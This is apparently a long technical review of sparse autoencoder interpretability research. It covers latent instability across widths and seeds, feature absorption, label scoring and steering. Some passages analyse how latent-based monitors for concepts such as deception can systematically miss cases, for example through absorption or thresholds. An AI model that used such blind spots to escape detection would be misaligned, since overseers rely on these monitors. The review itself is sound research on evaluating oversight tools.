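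Researchers converted a 768-latent SAE into a 1,536-latent one by adding the larger SAE's novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones, and they continued in stages up to 12,288 latents. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. One of these fires on "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the larger SAE's squared error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller SAE's is 0.59 higher. Narrow SAEs therefore leave some concepts out, as well as grouping others into broad categories.

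Some of the similar latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To split such latents into parts, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts labelled as scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same width as the meta-SAE.

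The labels of the parts carry information about the original latent. Given these labels, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the four wrong candidates were random latents, so the test wasn't hard, and the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The model may well have a feature for Einstein himself whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany. The evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence that wide SAEs contain only compounds. Either way, no width tested gave a complete set of indivisible units.

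Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever works best for the task. They acknowledge that their methods don't predict the best width and that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They also say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

### What changes with the random seed

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random seed, which sets its starting weights and, unlike its width, is chosen arbitrarily. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

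Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them one to one, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

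Latents without a match in the other SAE had less accurate labels on average, but some were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A single SAE therefore misses some latents that people would find meaningful. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while making them wider or letting more latents fire reduced it.

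Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that consistency is achievable with the right design, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. This score is the average similarity between paired latents, so it can't be compared directly with a share of matched latents. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

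Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues favour TopK. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which the latents are unique, apart from their order and scale, if no two combinations of *k* latents produce the same activation, the reconstruction is perfect and the data are varied enough. Real SAEs leave a reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In Song and colleagues' artificial test, TopK scored 0.97 for recovering the true features and a standard SAE scored 0.63. But that test had only 16 features, all equally common, and the SAE had the correct width and sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK does far worse when some features are common and most are rare.

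In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted, for each latent, how many of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in no more than 5%. Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number that roughly compensated for how seldom the unstable ones fire. The unstable latents were also more often about spelling, with 39% of their labels containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for the stable ones.

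Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are arbitrary axes in a region that every SAE finds. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and training doesn't favour any one pair. In support, they found that the space spanned by one SAE's unstable latents closely matched the space spanned by another's. They also made artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The latents for the 80 recurred in nearly every run, while those for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. Where latents do, no single one represents the concept, and a user would have to work with the whole region.

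More training helps only up to a point, since the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Pooling latents from several runs works better. The team removed near-duplicates from the pool, built a new SAE from the latents most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents, but making it required training several SAEs first.

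A latent that recurs across training runs isn't an accident of one run, but it may still not match a feature of the model. Correlations in the data cause hedging, where one latent mixes several features, so the same mixture could appear in every run.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. Defenders of SAEs can best reply by accepting this and pointing out that a tool can work without being the only possible one.

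Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide good evidence that two SAEs can be about equally useful while having mostly different latents. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference at reconstructing activations and at classifying a concept with a single latent. They also did about as well on a test of ablating the latents for one class without disturbing the other classes.

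This reply is enough for exploration, where a latent suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means. It is also enough for a detector built from several latents and checked against labelled examples, which can use any SAE in which some group of latents covers the concept. The same is true of amplification, which needs only one direction that produces the desired effect. Song and colleagues' claim that steering assumes consistent latents seems too strong, because someone who keeps using the same SAE and has measured what its coffee latent does doesn't need a second SAE to contain that latent.

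The reply doesn't justify claims that a feature is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features would let researchers verify that the model will never lie. If a third of the latents in one SAE are missing from eight others, failing to find another deception latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has no other deception feature. Users also need to recheck labels and steering results before applying them to a retrained SAE. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing reproducibility whenever individual latents are the object of study.

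### Ablating one of three latents

A divided concept causes the most trouble when a user tries to suppress it. If each of the three base64 latents fires only on its own kind of token, ablating the digit latent changes the activations only on digits. The later layers can still detect base64 from the surrounding letters, so the output may hardly change. On the digits, the ablation removes too much, because the latent's decoder direction contains what is specific to digits as well as what all base64 has in common.

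Suppose that three latents fire on the same token and add 3, 2 and 1 units along the concept's direction, for a total of 6. The later layers produce the same behaviour whenever the total exceeds 2.5. Ablating the latents one at a time leaves 3, 4 or 5 units, so the output never changes. A researcher who tests each latent separately would conclude that none of them matters, although ablating the two largest together leaves 1 unit and stops the behaviour.

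An SAE trained on the same model with another seed might divide the same 6 units into 5 and 1. Ablating its larger latent would leave only 1 unit and appear decisive, even though the model hasn't changed. So if ablating a single latent has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Ablating all the latents that share the concept would remove more of it, but would also combine their side effects, and part of the concept may remain in the reconstruction error, which ablating latents doesn't remove.

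## Latents that stay silent where their label applies

A latent that responds to only one thing can still fail to fire on some cases its label covers. The best-studied cause is absorption. For example, a general latent for words that start with S stays silent on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" supplies the S direction. Chanin and colleagues named the effect in a study of first letters and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

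### Why sparsity favours absorption

Absorption can arise when one feature implies another. Every token that spells "short" also starts with S, so "short" is the child feature and "starts with S" is the parent. In the artificial data that Chanin and colleagues used, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. The parent's direction **p** and the child's direction **c** are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE has one latent for each feature.

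A human reader would want the parent latent to fire on all 25%. With absorption, it fires only when the parent feature occurs without the child feature, and the child latent's decoder direction becomes **p** + **c**.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents (parent, child) | With absorption (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
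| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sparsity penalty, divided by λ | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

Both arrangements reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The penalty described earlier multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, and **p** + **c** has length √2. The penalty with absorption is therefore 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414, or about 0.271. It would be 0.25 if the penalty ignored these lengths, as it does in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, and both values are lower than the penalty without absorption.

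Training can also reach absorption in small steps. Let the parent's encoder be **p** − δ**c** and the child's decoder be **c** + δ**p**, where δ runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are present, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

which is exact for every δ. The penalty on such an input is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. This shows that absorption beats separate latents, though not that it beats every other arrangement. When Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on these data, the SAE recovered all the features if they were independent and learned absorption if the child required the parent.

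Absorption also occurs in SAEs without a sparsity penalty. It appeared when the team trained a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents directly. When the parent latent stays silent, another latent can be active within that limit, which improves the reconstruction.

Absorption occurs here even though the SAE has one latent for each feature, whereas hedging, the mixing of correlated features described earlier, comes from having too few latents. When mathematics split into algebra and geometry, the general latent disappeared, but in absorption the parent latent survives because the parent often occurs alone. Its label looks right. In the example, it fires only on inputs that contain the parent, but it misses 20% of them.

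Ablating the parent latent removes the parent feature from the 80% of its tokens where the latent is active. On the other 20%, the latent is already zero, so ablating it changes nothing and later layers still receive **p** from the child latent. Ablating the child latent removes the parent feature along with the child feature. Adding ten units of the child's decoder direction to get more "short" also adds ten units of "starts with S". Adding the parent's decoder direction works as intended on every token, because that direction contains only **p**. Clamping the parent latent to 10 gives a total of 10 along **p** on most tokens, but 11 where the child latent already contributes 1.

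Absorption can also be partial. In one test, where the strength of the parent feature varied between inputs, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on an input that contained both features at strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. In another test, where the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would detect the parent feature alongside the child in the second test but miss it in the first. A lower threshold would catch more of these activations, but many latents are least consistent when they activate weakly.

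### How "short" lost its S

Chanin and colleagues found a case in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and identifies such tokens with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". The information is present, since an ordinary probe can identify the first letter from the activation at that token and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and also on "SHORT" and other variants.

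Latent 1085 adds roughly as much along the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent would. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. Someone reading only a list of similarities might dismiss it.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, the team prompted it with several words, each followed by its first letter, and then a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. They ablated one latent at a time at the final word and measured the change in the difference between the model's raw score for the correct letter and its average raw score for the other 25. For "short", ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

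Latent 1085 might have had this effect through other information it carries about the word. To test this, the team removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder and ablated what remained, and the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that, in this case, the latent carries the first-letter information and the model relies on it. A label such as "the word short" would not have suggested that ablating this latent impairs spelling.

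The same team also tried to change the letter the model names by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual value. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the averages hid that the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a silent latent to zero changes nothing, but the team didn't test whether it was the cause.

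### Counting absorbed tokens

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first find a letter's main latents with the sparse probes described earlier, so that a split into upper and lower case doesn't count as absorption. They then collect the tokens on which all the main latents are silent although an ordinary probe identifies the letter. For each of these tokens, they estimate how much ablating each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions: its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is above 0.025, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

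$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of the letter's tokens that the probe identifies}}$$

The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but argues that the exact values matter little and that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well.

"A is for Absorption" describes its measured absorption rate as a probable underestimate. If two latents share the absorbed direction and have effects of 4 and 3.5, the token isn't counted, because the larger effect doesn't exceed the other by the required 1.0. The token also isn't counted if the main latent fires at even a small fraction of its usual strength, so partial absorption goes unrecorded. The method also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer, and ablating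 latents at the original word has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, revised the measure to fix these problems. Their benchmark scores SAEs on eight tests, and they applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Instead of ablating latents, they calculate how much each one adds along the probe's direction. Let *M* be the total from the main latents and *A* the total from the other latents that point the same way. If the main latents fall short of the whole activation's value along that direction, the token's score is

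$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. Suppose the main latent adds 1 unit and two others add 2 and 1. The score is 3/4, whereas the original measure would record no absorption because the main latent is active. The final figure is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The revised score works at every layer and covers shared and partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. It may also overcount, because with the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, any other latent with a positive component along the probe's direction contributes to *A*, however small the component. When a hundred latents are active on a token, some will overlap with the probe by chance. The score therefore seems more useful for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many cases a latent misses.

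In those comparisons, the original ReLU design had the most absorption. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption grew in every design, though only slightly in matryoshka SAEs. Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than a design called p-annealing but had more absorption, so good reconstruction did not reliably indicate low absorption.

Rates also vary widely between public SAEs, so a rate measured on one model's SAEs may not apply to another's. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) ran the benchmark on several SAEs before deleting any of the models' weights. Full absorption averaged 7.5% across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, rising from 3.5% in the early layers to 13.7% in the late ones. For Mistral 7B it was 41.5%, but from SAEs at only three layers.

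### Overlap instead of containment

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, argue that most absorption doesn't involve a concept that fits neatly inside a broader category, as "short" fits inside the category of words that start with S. They examined 36 of the benchmark's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens and found 7,067 latents that absorbed at least one letter.

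In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for "starts with S" misses 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. It fires on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. It responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a special case of it.

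Most of the other absorbing latents fire on a word or word stem, often along with its translations. One fires on "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". On average, about half of the tokens an absorbing latent fires on don't start with the letter it absorbs.

Zhang and colleagues also report that every absorbing latent fired on some tokens where the letter's main latent did not. This is weak evidence, because the definition of absorption already requires it. The stronger evidence is that absorbing latents also fired on tokens that don't start with the letter. This shows that absorption can affect concepts that merely overlap, so it can occur in many more cases than if it required a strict hierarchy.

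Partial overlap between two features can be enough for one latent's decoder to include the other feature's direction. Suppose a latent for "st" fires at strength 1, 56% of its tokens also contain the S feature at strength 1, and the SAE has no room to activate the S latent on those tokens. If the "st" decoder includes β units of the S direction, the average squared error along that direction is 0.56(1 − β)² + 0.44β². This error falls from 0.56 when β is 0 to about 0.25 when β is 0.56, even though the added S direction is wrong on 44% of the tokens. Steering with this latent would then push towards an initial S in words that have none.

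Why the main latent is silent depends on the SAE's design. A ReLU latent is silent when its encoder's output is zero or negative. A TopK latent can also be silent when its output is positive but not among the *k* largest. In TopK SAEs with an L0 of 20, Zhang and colleagues found that the main latent's output was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder had detected the letter, but the selection step discarded the result. The main latent usually ranked far too low to be selected, with a median rank on such tokens between 500 and 2,900 at an L0 of 80 or more.

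### Other reasons for silence

Many misses have causes other than absorption. Across all 36 SAEs, when a letter's latent missed a token, Zhang and colleagues attributed the miss to absorption only 19% of the time. In wide and sparse TopK SAEs, the share was 50–71%. The correlation between an SAE's overall miss rate and its absorption rate was only 0.15.

Sometimes the SAE has no latent for the concept. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the latents closest to a letter fired on only 9–70% of its tokens. On the remaining tokens, usually no other latent fired for the letter, so it was missing from the SAE's description of the activation.

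In other cases the model represents the concept only weakly. The latent for B tends to miss Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the latent for M misses those beginning with "me-". A probe identified 84 "ber-" verbs and 243 "me-" verbs that these latents missed. Other latents had absorbed only 1 of the 84 and 6 of the 243, so fixing absorption wouldn't help with the rest.

A latent may also represent something slightly different from its label. Zhang and colleagues found that the latent that best covers a letter usually responds to that letter near the start of a token, including as the second character. The latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Whether silence counts as a miss depends on the label, so a better label would remove some misses, but the latent would be no better at detecting what the user originally wanted.

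These results come from one spelling task on isolated tokens, with thresholds that the researchers set by hand, so they give no estimate of how often a latent for deception would fail to activate on deception. They do show that a low absorption score isn't enough to conclude that a concept is absent when its latent is inactive.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to let more latents fire. Zhang and colleagues tracked the main latent for each letter in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, at three values of L0. The figures are averages over the 26 letters.

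| | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the letter where only a more specific latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Precision of the main latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters for which the main latent fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

Absorption nearly disappears at an L0 of 160 and is gone at 640, but by then the main latent is polysemantic, firing on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. An intermediate L0 gives the best F1 of the three, although the main latent is still wrong more often than right when it fires. Chanin and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in Gemma Scope, where SAEs with a low L0 had precise letter latents that missed many cases, and those with a high L0 had letter latents that detected most cases but also fired on many false ones. The best L0 also differed by letter,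 and for a rare letter such as Z it was the lowest available.

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective instead. They arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. In the toy example, suppose the smallest group contains only the parent latent. If that latent fires on all of the parent's inputs, the group misses only the child, a squared error of 1 on 5% of inputs, or 0.05 on average. If it doesn't fire when the child is present, the group misses both features on those inputs, and its average error is 0.10. Absorption still reduces the penalty by about 0.03λ but now adds 0.05 in error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7, far more than the 0.00003 used in the toy experiment.

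The drawback is the hedging described earlier. A fifth of the parent's inputs also contain the child, so the small group reconstructs inputs best if the parent latent's decoder direction becomes **p** + 0.2**c**. The parent latent then fires whenever it should, but steering with it also adds a little of the child.

On Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption at the usual L0 values of about 40 to 200. They also did best on several tests of whether a user can change or remove one concept without disturbing others. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage, and they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0. Someone who wants to steer with or ablate a general concept would probably accept slightly worse reconstruction for a latent that fires more consistently.

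Chanin and colleagues suggest two other remedies but didn't test them: penalties that treat related latents as a group, and meta-SAEs, which break latents into parts. They also suggest detecting absorption from the SAE's weights, by comparing a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the toy example, the parent's encoder points along **p** − **c** and its decoder along **p**, so their cosine similarity is 0.71, whereas it is 1 for a feature independent of the others. This would need no labelled examples, but they note that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons.

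A user could also leave the SAE unchanged and monitor the absorbing latents along with the main one, but this would take many latents. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and the 26 most important accounted for only half of the absorbed tokens. An alarm triggered by any of these latents would also often be false, because about half of the tokens on which such a latent fires don't begin with the letter.

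### Monitoring with latents or with probes

Which cases a latent misses matters as much as how many. Suppose a latent misses 20% of relevant tokens at random. A monitor using it would miss all five relevant tokens in a text only 0.03% of the time. If the misses are instead concentrated in one kind of case, as with absorption, the monitor could miss all five tokens in a text of that kind. For example, a latent for deception might activate on most deceptive text but not on fraudulent invoices, because a latent for invoices carries the deception direction there. Monitoring more of each text wouldn't help. Reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly wouldn't help either, because they never include the cases it misses.

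A probe trained on labelled examples can be used instead of a latent to detect a concept. Chanin and colleagues compared the two methods at identifying a token's first letter, choosing for each letter the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The latents' performance varied widely between Gemma Scope SAEs, but none matched the probe's average F1.

This comparison favours the probe in some ways. The team trained it for this task on 80% of the vocabulary and tested it on the remaining 20%, so the result doesn't show how well either detector would work on an unfamiliar kind of text. A probe can also learn to detect something that merely occurs alongside the concept in its training examples, and its accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

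But a more basic reason to expect the result is that an ordinary linear probe could learn the same rule as any single ReLU latent, which fires when **w** · **x** + *b* is above zero. The probe is trained to separate positive examples from negative ones, whereas the latent is trained to reconstruct activations with few active latents, which in the toy example led to an encoder that subtracts the child feature. With enough representative examples, the probe should therefore do at least about as well as the latent.

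SAEs make concepts easier to find in single units. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 35 classification tasks, including professions, product reviews, programming languages and news topics. A classifier that used a single dimension of the residual stream had an accuracy of 0.65, and one that used a single well-chosen latent did clearly better. The researchers also acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

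A latent is most useful for detection when nobody has labelled examples or knows in advance what to look for. It can point to a concept the model seems to represent and to texts where that concept appears. Relying on it as a safeguard is harder to justify, because the user needs to know how often it fails to activate when its label applies. Measuring that requires labelled examples, including unusual ones, and anyone who has those can train a probe instead.

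## How latents get their labels, and what label scores show

A public SAE usually has at least 16,000 latents, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels and usually score them too. A label can get a high score even if it covers only a small part of what the latent responds to, or if it is far too broad.

### From activating texts to a label

To label a latent, researchers run a large collection of text through the language model and its SAE and record how strongly the latent fires on every token. They pick some excerpts in which it fires, mark the active tokens, ask a language model what the excerpts have in common, and use the answer as the label. Kim and colleagues trace the method to Bills and colleagues, who used it on single neurons in 2023. Neuronpedia, a public website, applies the method to many SAEs and shows each latent's label beside excerpts that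 activate the latent.

A latent's label depends on which excerpts the labelling model sees. Korznikov and colleagues gave the model up to 15 of the excerpts that activated the latent most strongly. Kim and colleagues took five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that the label would also reflect weaker activations. They also had three different models label each latent, reasoning that a description is more reliable if several models produce it independently. They acknowledge that the models may share biases, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

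### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To score a label, researchers give it to a language model and measure how well the model predicts the latent's activity on texts that the labelling model didn't see.

In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the latent activates at each token. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a scale from 0 to 10 and averaged the possible values, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.5, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the prediction is 5.8. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all half the true value would still get a perfect score of 1.

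Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that simulation needs a capable model and a lot of computation. Newer tests use simpler questions. In detection, the question is whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it is whether the latent fires on a highlighted token.

Detection and fuzzing scores can differ. Suppose a latent fires on the full stop at the end of every sentence about coffee, and its label is "coffee". The label scores well at detection because the latent fires in the excerpts about coffee. It scores badly at fuzzing because the scoring model predicts from the label that the latent fires on the word "coffee", not on the full stop. Ablating the latent at the word "coffee" would change nothing, because the latent is inactive there.

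A more demanding test replaces the latents' real activations during a forward pass with activations that a language model predicts from each latent's label. If the labels are accurate and complete, the model being studied should still work almost as well. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

### A label with 98% accuracy and 30% recall

Take a collection of 100,000 short texts and a latent with the label "mentions of coffee". The latent fires on 1,000 of the texts.

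| | Texts | Texts that mention coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires, 100 strongest | 100 | 96 |
| Latent fires, the other 900 | 900 | 204 |
| Latent silent | 99,000 | 80 |

A detection test uses 50 of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and 50 random texts on which it doesn't fire. The scoring model answers "fires" whenever a text mentions coffee. It gets about 48 of the first group right. Fewer than one in a thousand texts on which the latent doesn't fire mention coffee, so the model will probably get all 50 of the second group right too, for an accuracy of about 98%.

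But only 300 of the 1,000 texts on which the latent fires mention coffee, so the label's recall is 30%. If the test had drawn its 50 active texts from all 1,000, the scoring model would have identified about 15 of them, and the accuracy would have been 65%.

The label's recall equals the latent's precision as a coffee detector. Seven out of ten of the latent's detections would be false. Ablating the latent would also change 700 texts unrelated to coffee, although less than the texts that activate it most strongly.

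Paulo and Belrose measured, without using labels, how often real latents behave like this. They showed a judge four excerpts on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and asked the judge to pick the odd one out. All four active excerpts came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. The SAEs came from a very small model, with 135 million parameters, and the human judges were the two researchers.

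On 56 latents, the human judges were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. On the strongest tenth of activations, they were right 78% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. So weak activations are harder to interpret, though they are far from random, and the clearest latents stayed clear even at their weakest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's judgements agreed closely with the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

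In a variant of the test, the latent fired on all five excerpts, but one came from a different tenth of the range. When that excerpt was weak and the other four were among the strongest, a language model picked it out 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The model did worse than chance at picking out a strong excerpt among weak ones. If most latents stood for one thing that is simply present or absent, it should have done no better than chance in either case. If they stood for something that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is, it should have done equally well in both. For many latents, then, a label that fits the strongest excerpts probably doesn't fit the weakest.

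### Near misses that the test never includes

A label can also be too broad. Suppose another latent fires on 1,000 of the 100,000 texts, all about coffee, and its label is "drinks". Drinks appear in 5,000 texts, so the latent fires on only a fifth of the texts the label covers. The other 4,000 are among the 99,000 silent texts. A random sample of 50 silent texts contains about two of them, and the label again scores about 98%. If the tester chose all 50 silent texts from the ones about tea, wine and water, the label would score 50%, the same as guessing.

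Han and colleagues found an overly broad label for a latent in a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE, for the open model Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia's label described English negative contractions with "n't". The latent fired on "can't" but had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". Most random excerpts would not have exposed this, since few contain a negative contraction that doesn't activate the latent.

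Another of their latents, in Gemma-2-2B, fires on locking, which is code that stops several processes from changing the same data at once. It does not fire on "He turned the lock on the door." Neuronpedia's label, which mentioned synchronization between threads, was roughly right, but readers could not tell from it whether the latent also fired on ordinary locks.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure. Latent 1943 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model wrote a sentence to fit this label, about wrapping a button in an HTML template, but the latent's activation on it was zero. The paper's own method produced a label about Google's programming language Dart and some of its standard components. A sentence written to fit that label activated the latent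 at 135.5.

Their other main example is latent 31936 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which GPT-5 had labelled "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate it, while a sentence listing invented film titles with the word "Hates" activated it at 12.4. He and colleagues call the label a hallucination, but GPT-5 more likely generalised much too far from a real pattern, since "hates" is itself a third-person verb ending in "-s".

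The improved labels may not be right either. The film sentence contains both the word "Hates" and a list of titles, so it can't show whether the latent needs both. The Dart sentence contains five or six terms from the language, any of which might be enough to activate the latent. Settling this would require testing the latents on "she hates Mondays" in an ordinary conversation and on Dart code without the named components.

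### Labels that change with the text collection

In both examples, the invented sentence activated the latent more strongly than anything in Neuronpedia's records, where the maximum activation was 80.6 for the Dart latent and 3.0 for the "Hates" latent. The excerpts given to a labelling model are therefore only the strongest in one collection. A different collection, with more Dart code or film titles, might lead to a different label.

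This also affects steering strengths set as multiples of a latent's maximum activation. A single invented sentence activated the "Hates" latent at about four times its recorded maximum, so "ten times the maximum" could mean 30 or 124.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use an imaginary translation model to explain the underlying problem. In its training texts, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. When the model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, one neuron leads it to choose the masculine "el". "Doctor" and "man" describe the neuron's activity in the training texts equally well. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. Responding to men would be unobjectionable. Finding out which it responds to requires texts in which the two differ, such as a sentence about a male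 nurse. Similarly, if two descriptions of a latent fit the original text collection equally well, a labelling model that sees only excerpts from that collection cannot tell which is right.

What an SAE learns also depends on its training texts. Lee and colleagues, citing Kissane and others, report that a refusal feature identified on chat-formatted text failed to generalise to web text. Few web pages contain an assistant declining a request, so an SAE trained on them is unlikely to learn a latent for it. A user looking for a refusal latent in such an SAE may choose one whose label merely sounds right.

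### Reading a steering vector with an SAE

Training data matters in another way when people use an SAE to interpret a steering vector. Many steering vectors don't come from an SAE. A common recipe takes the average activation on texts with some property, such as a cheerful tone, and subtracts the average on texts without it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{+} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-}$$

Passing **v** through the encoder and reading the labels of the latents that fire can give a badly wrong picture of what **v** contains, because the SAE learned from activations, and **v** is a difference between activations.

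One problem is that a latent's threshold is learned on whole activations, while **v** is a difference between activations. Suppose a component shared by all activations adds 5 to the encoder input of a latent for cheerfulness, a cheerful text adds another 2, and the learned bias is −6. On a cheerful text, the latent's activation is 5 + 2 − 6 = 1. On any other text, the sum is 5 − 6 = −1, so the latent doesn't fire. Subtraction removes the shared component from **v**, so the sum for **v** is 2 − 6 = −4, and the latent doesn't fire even though **v** consists only of cheerfulness.

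The absence of the common part can also make a latent fire. Suppose the common part contributes −5 to some other latent, whose bias is 4.5. That latent is normally silent, because the sum is −0.5. But **v** lacks the common part, so the latent fires at 4.5 even if **v** has nothing to do with its label. It would do the same on any steering vector with no component along its encoder direction.

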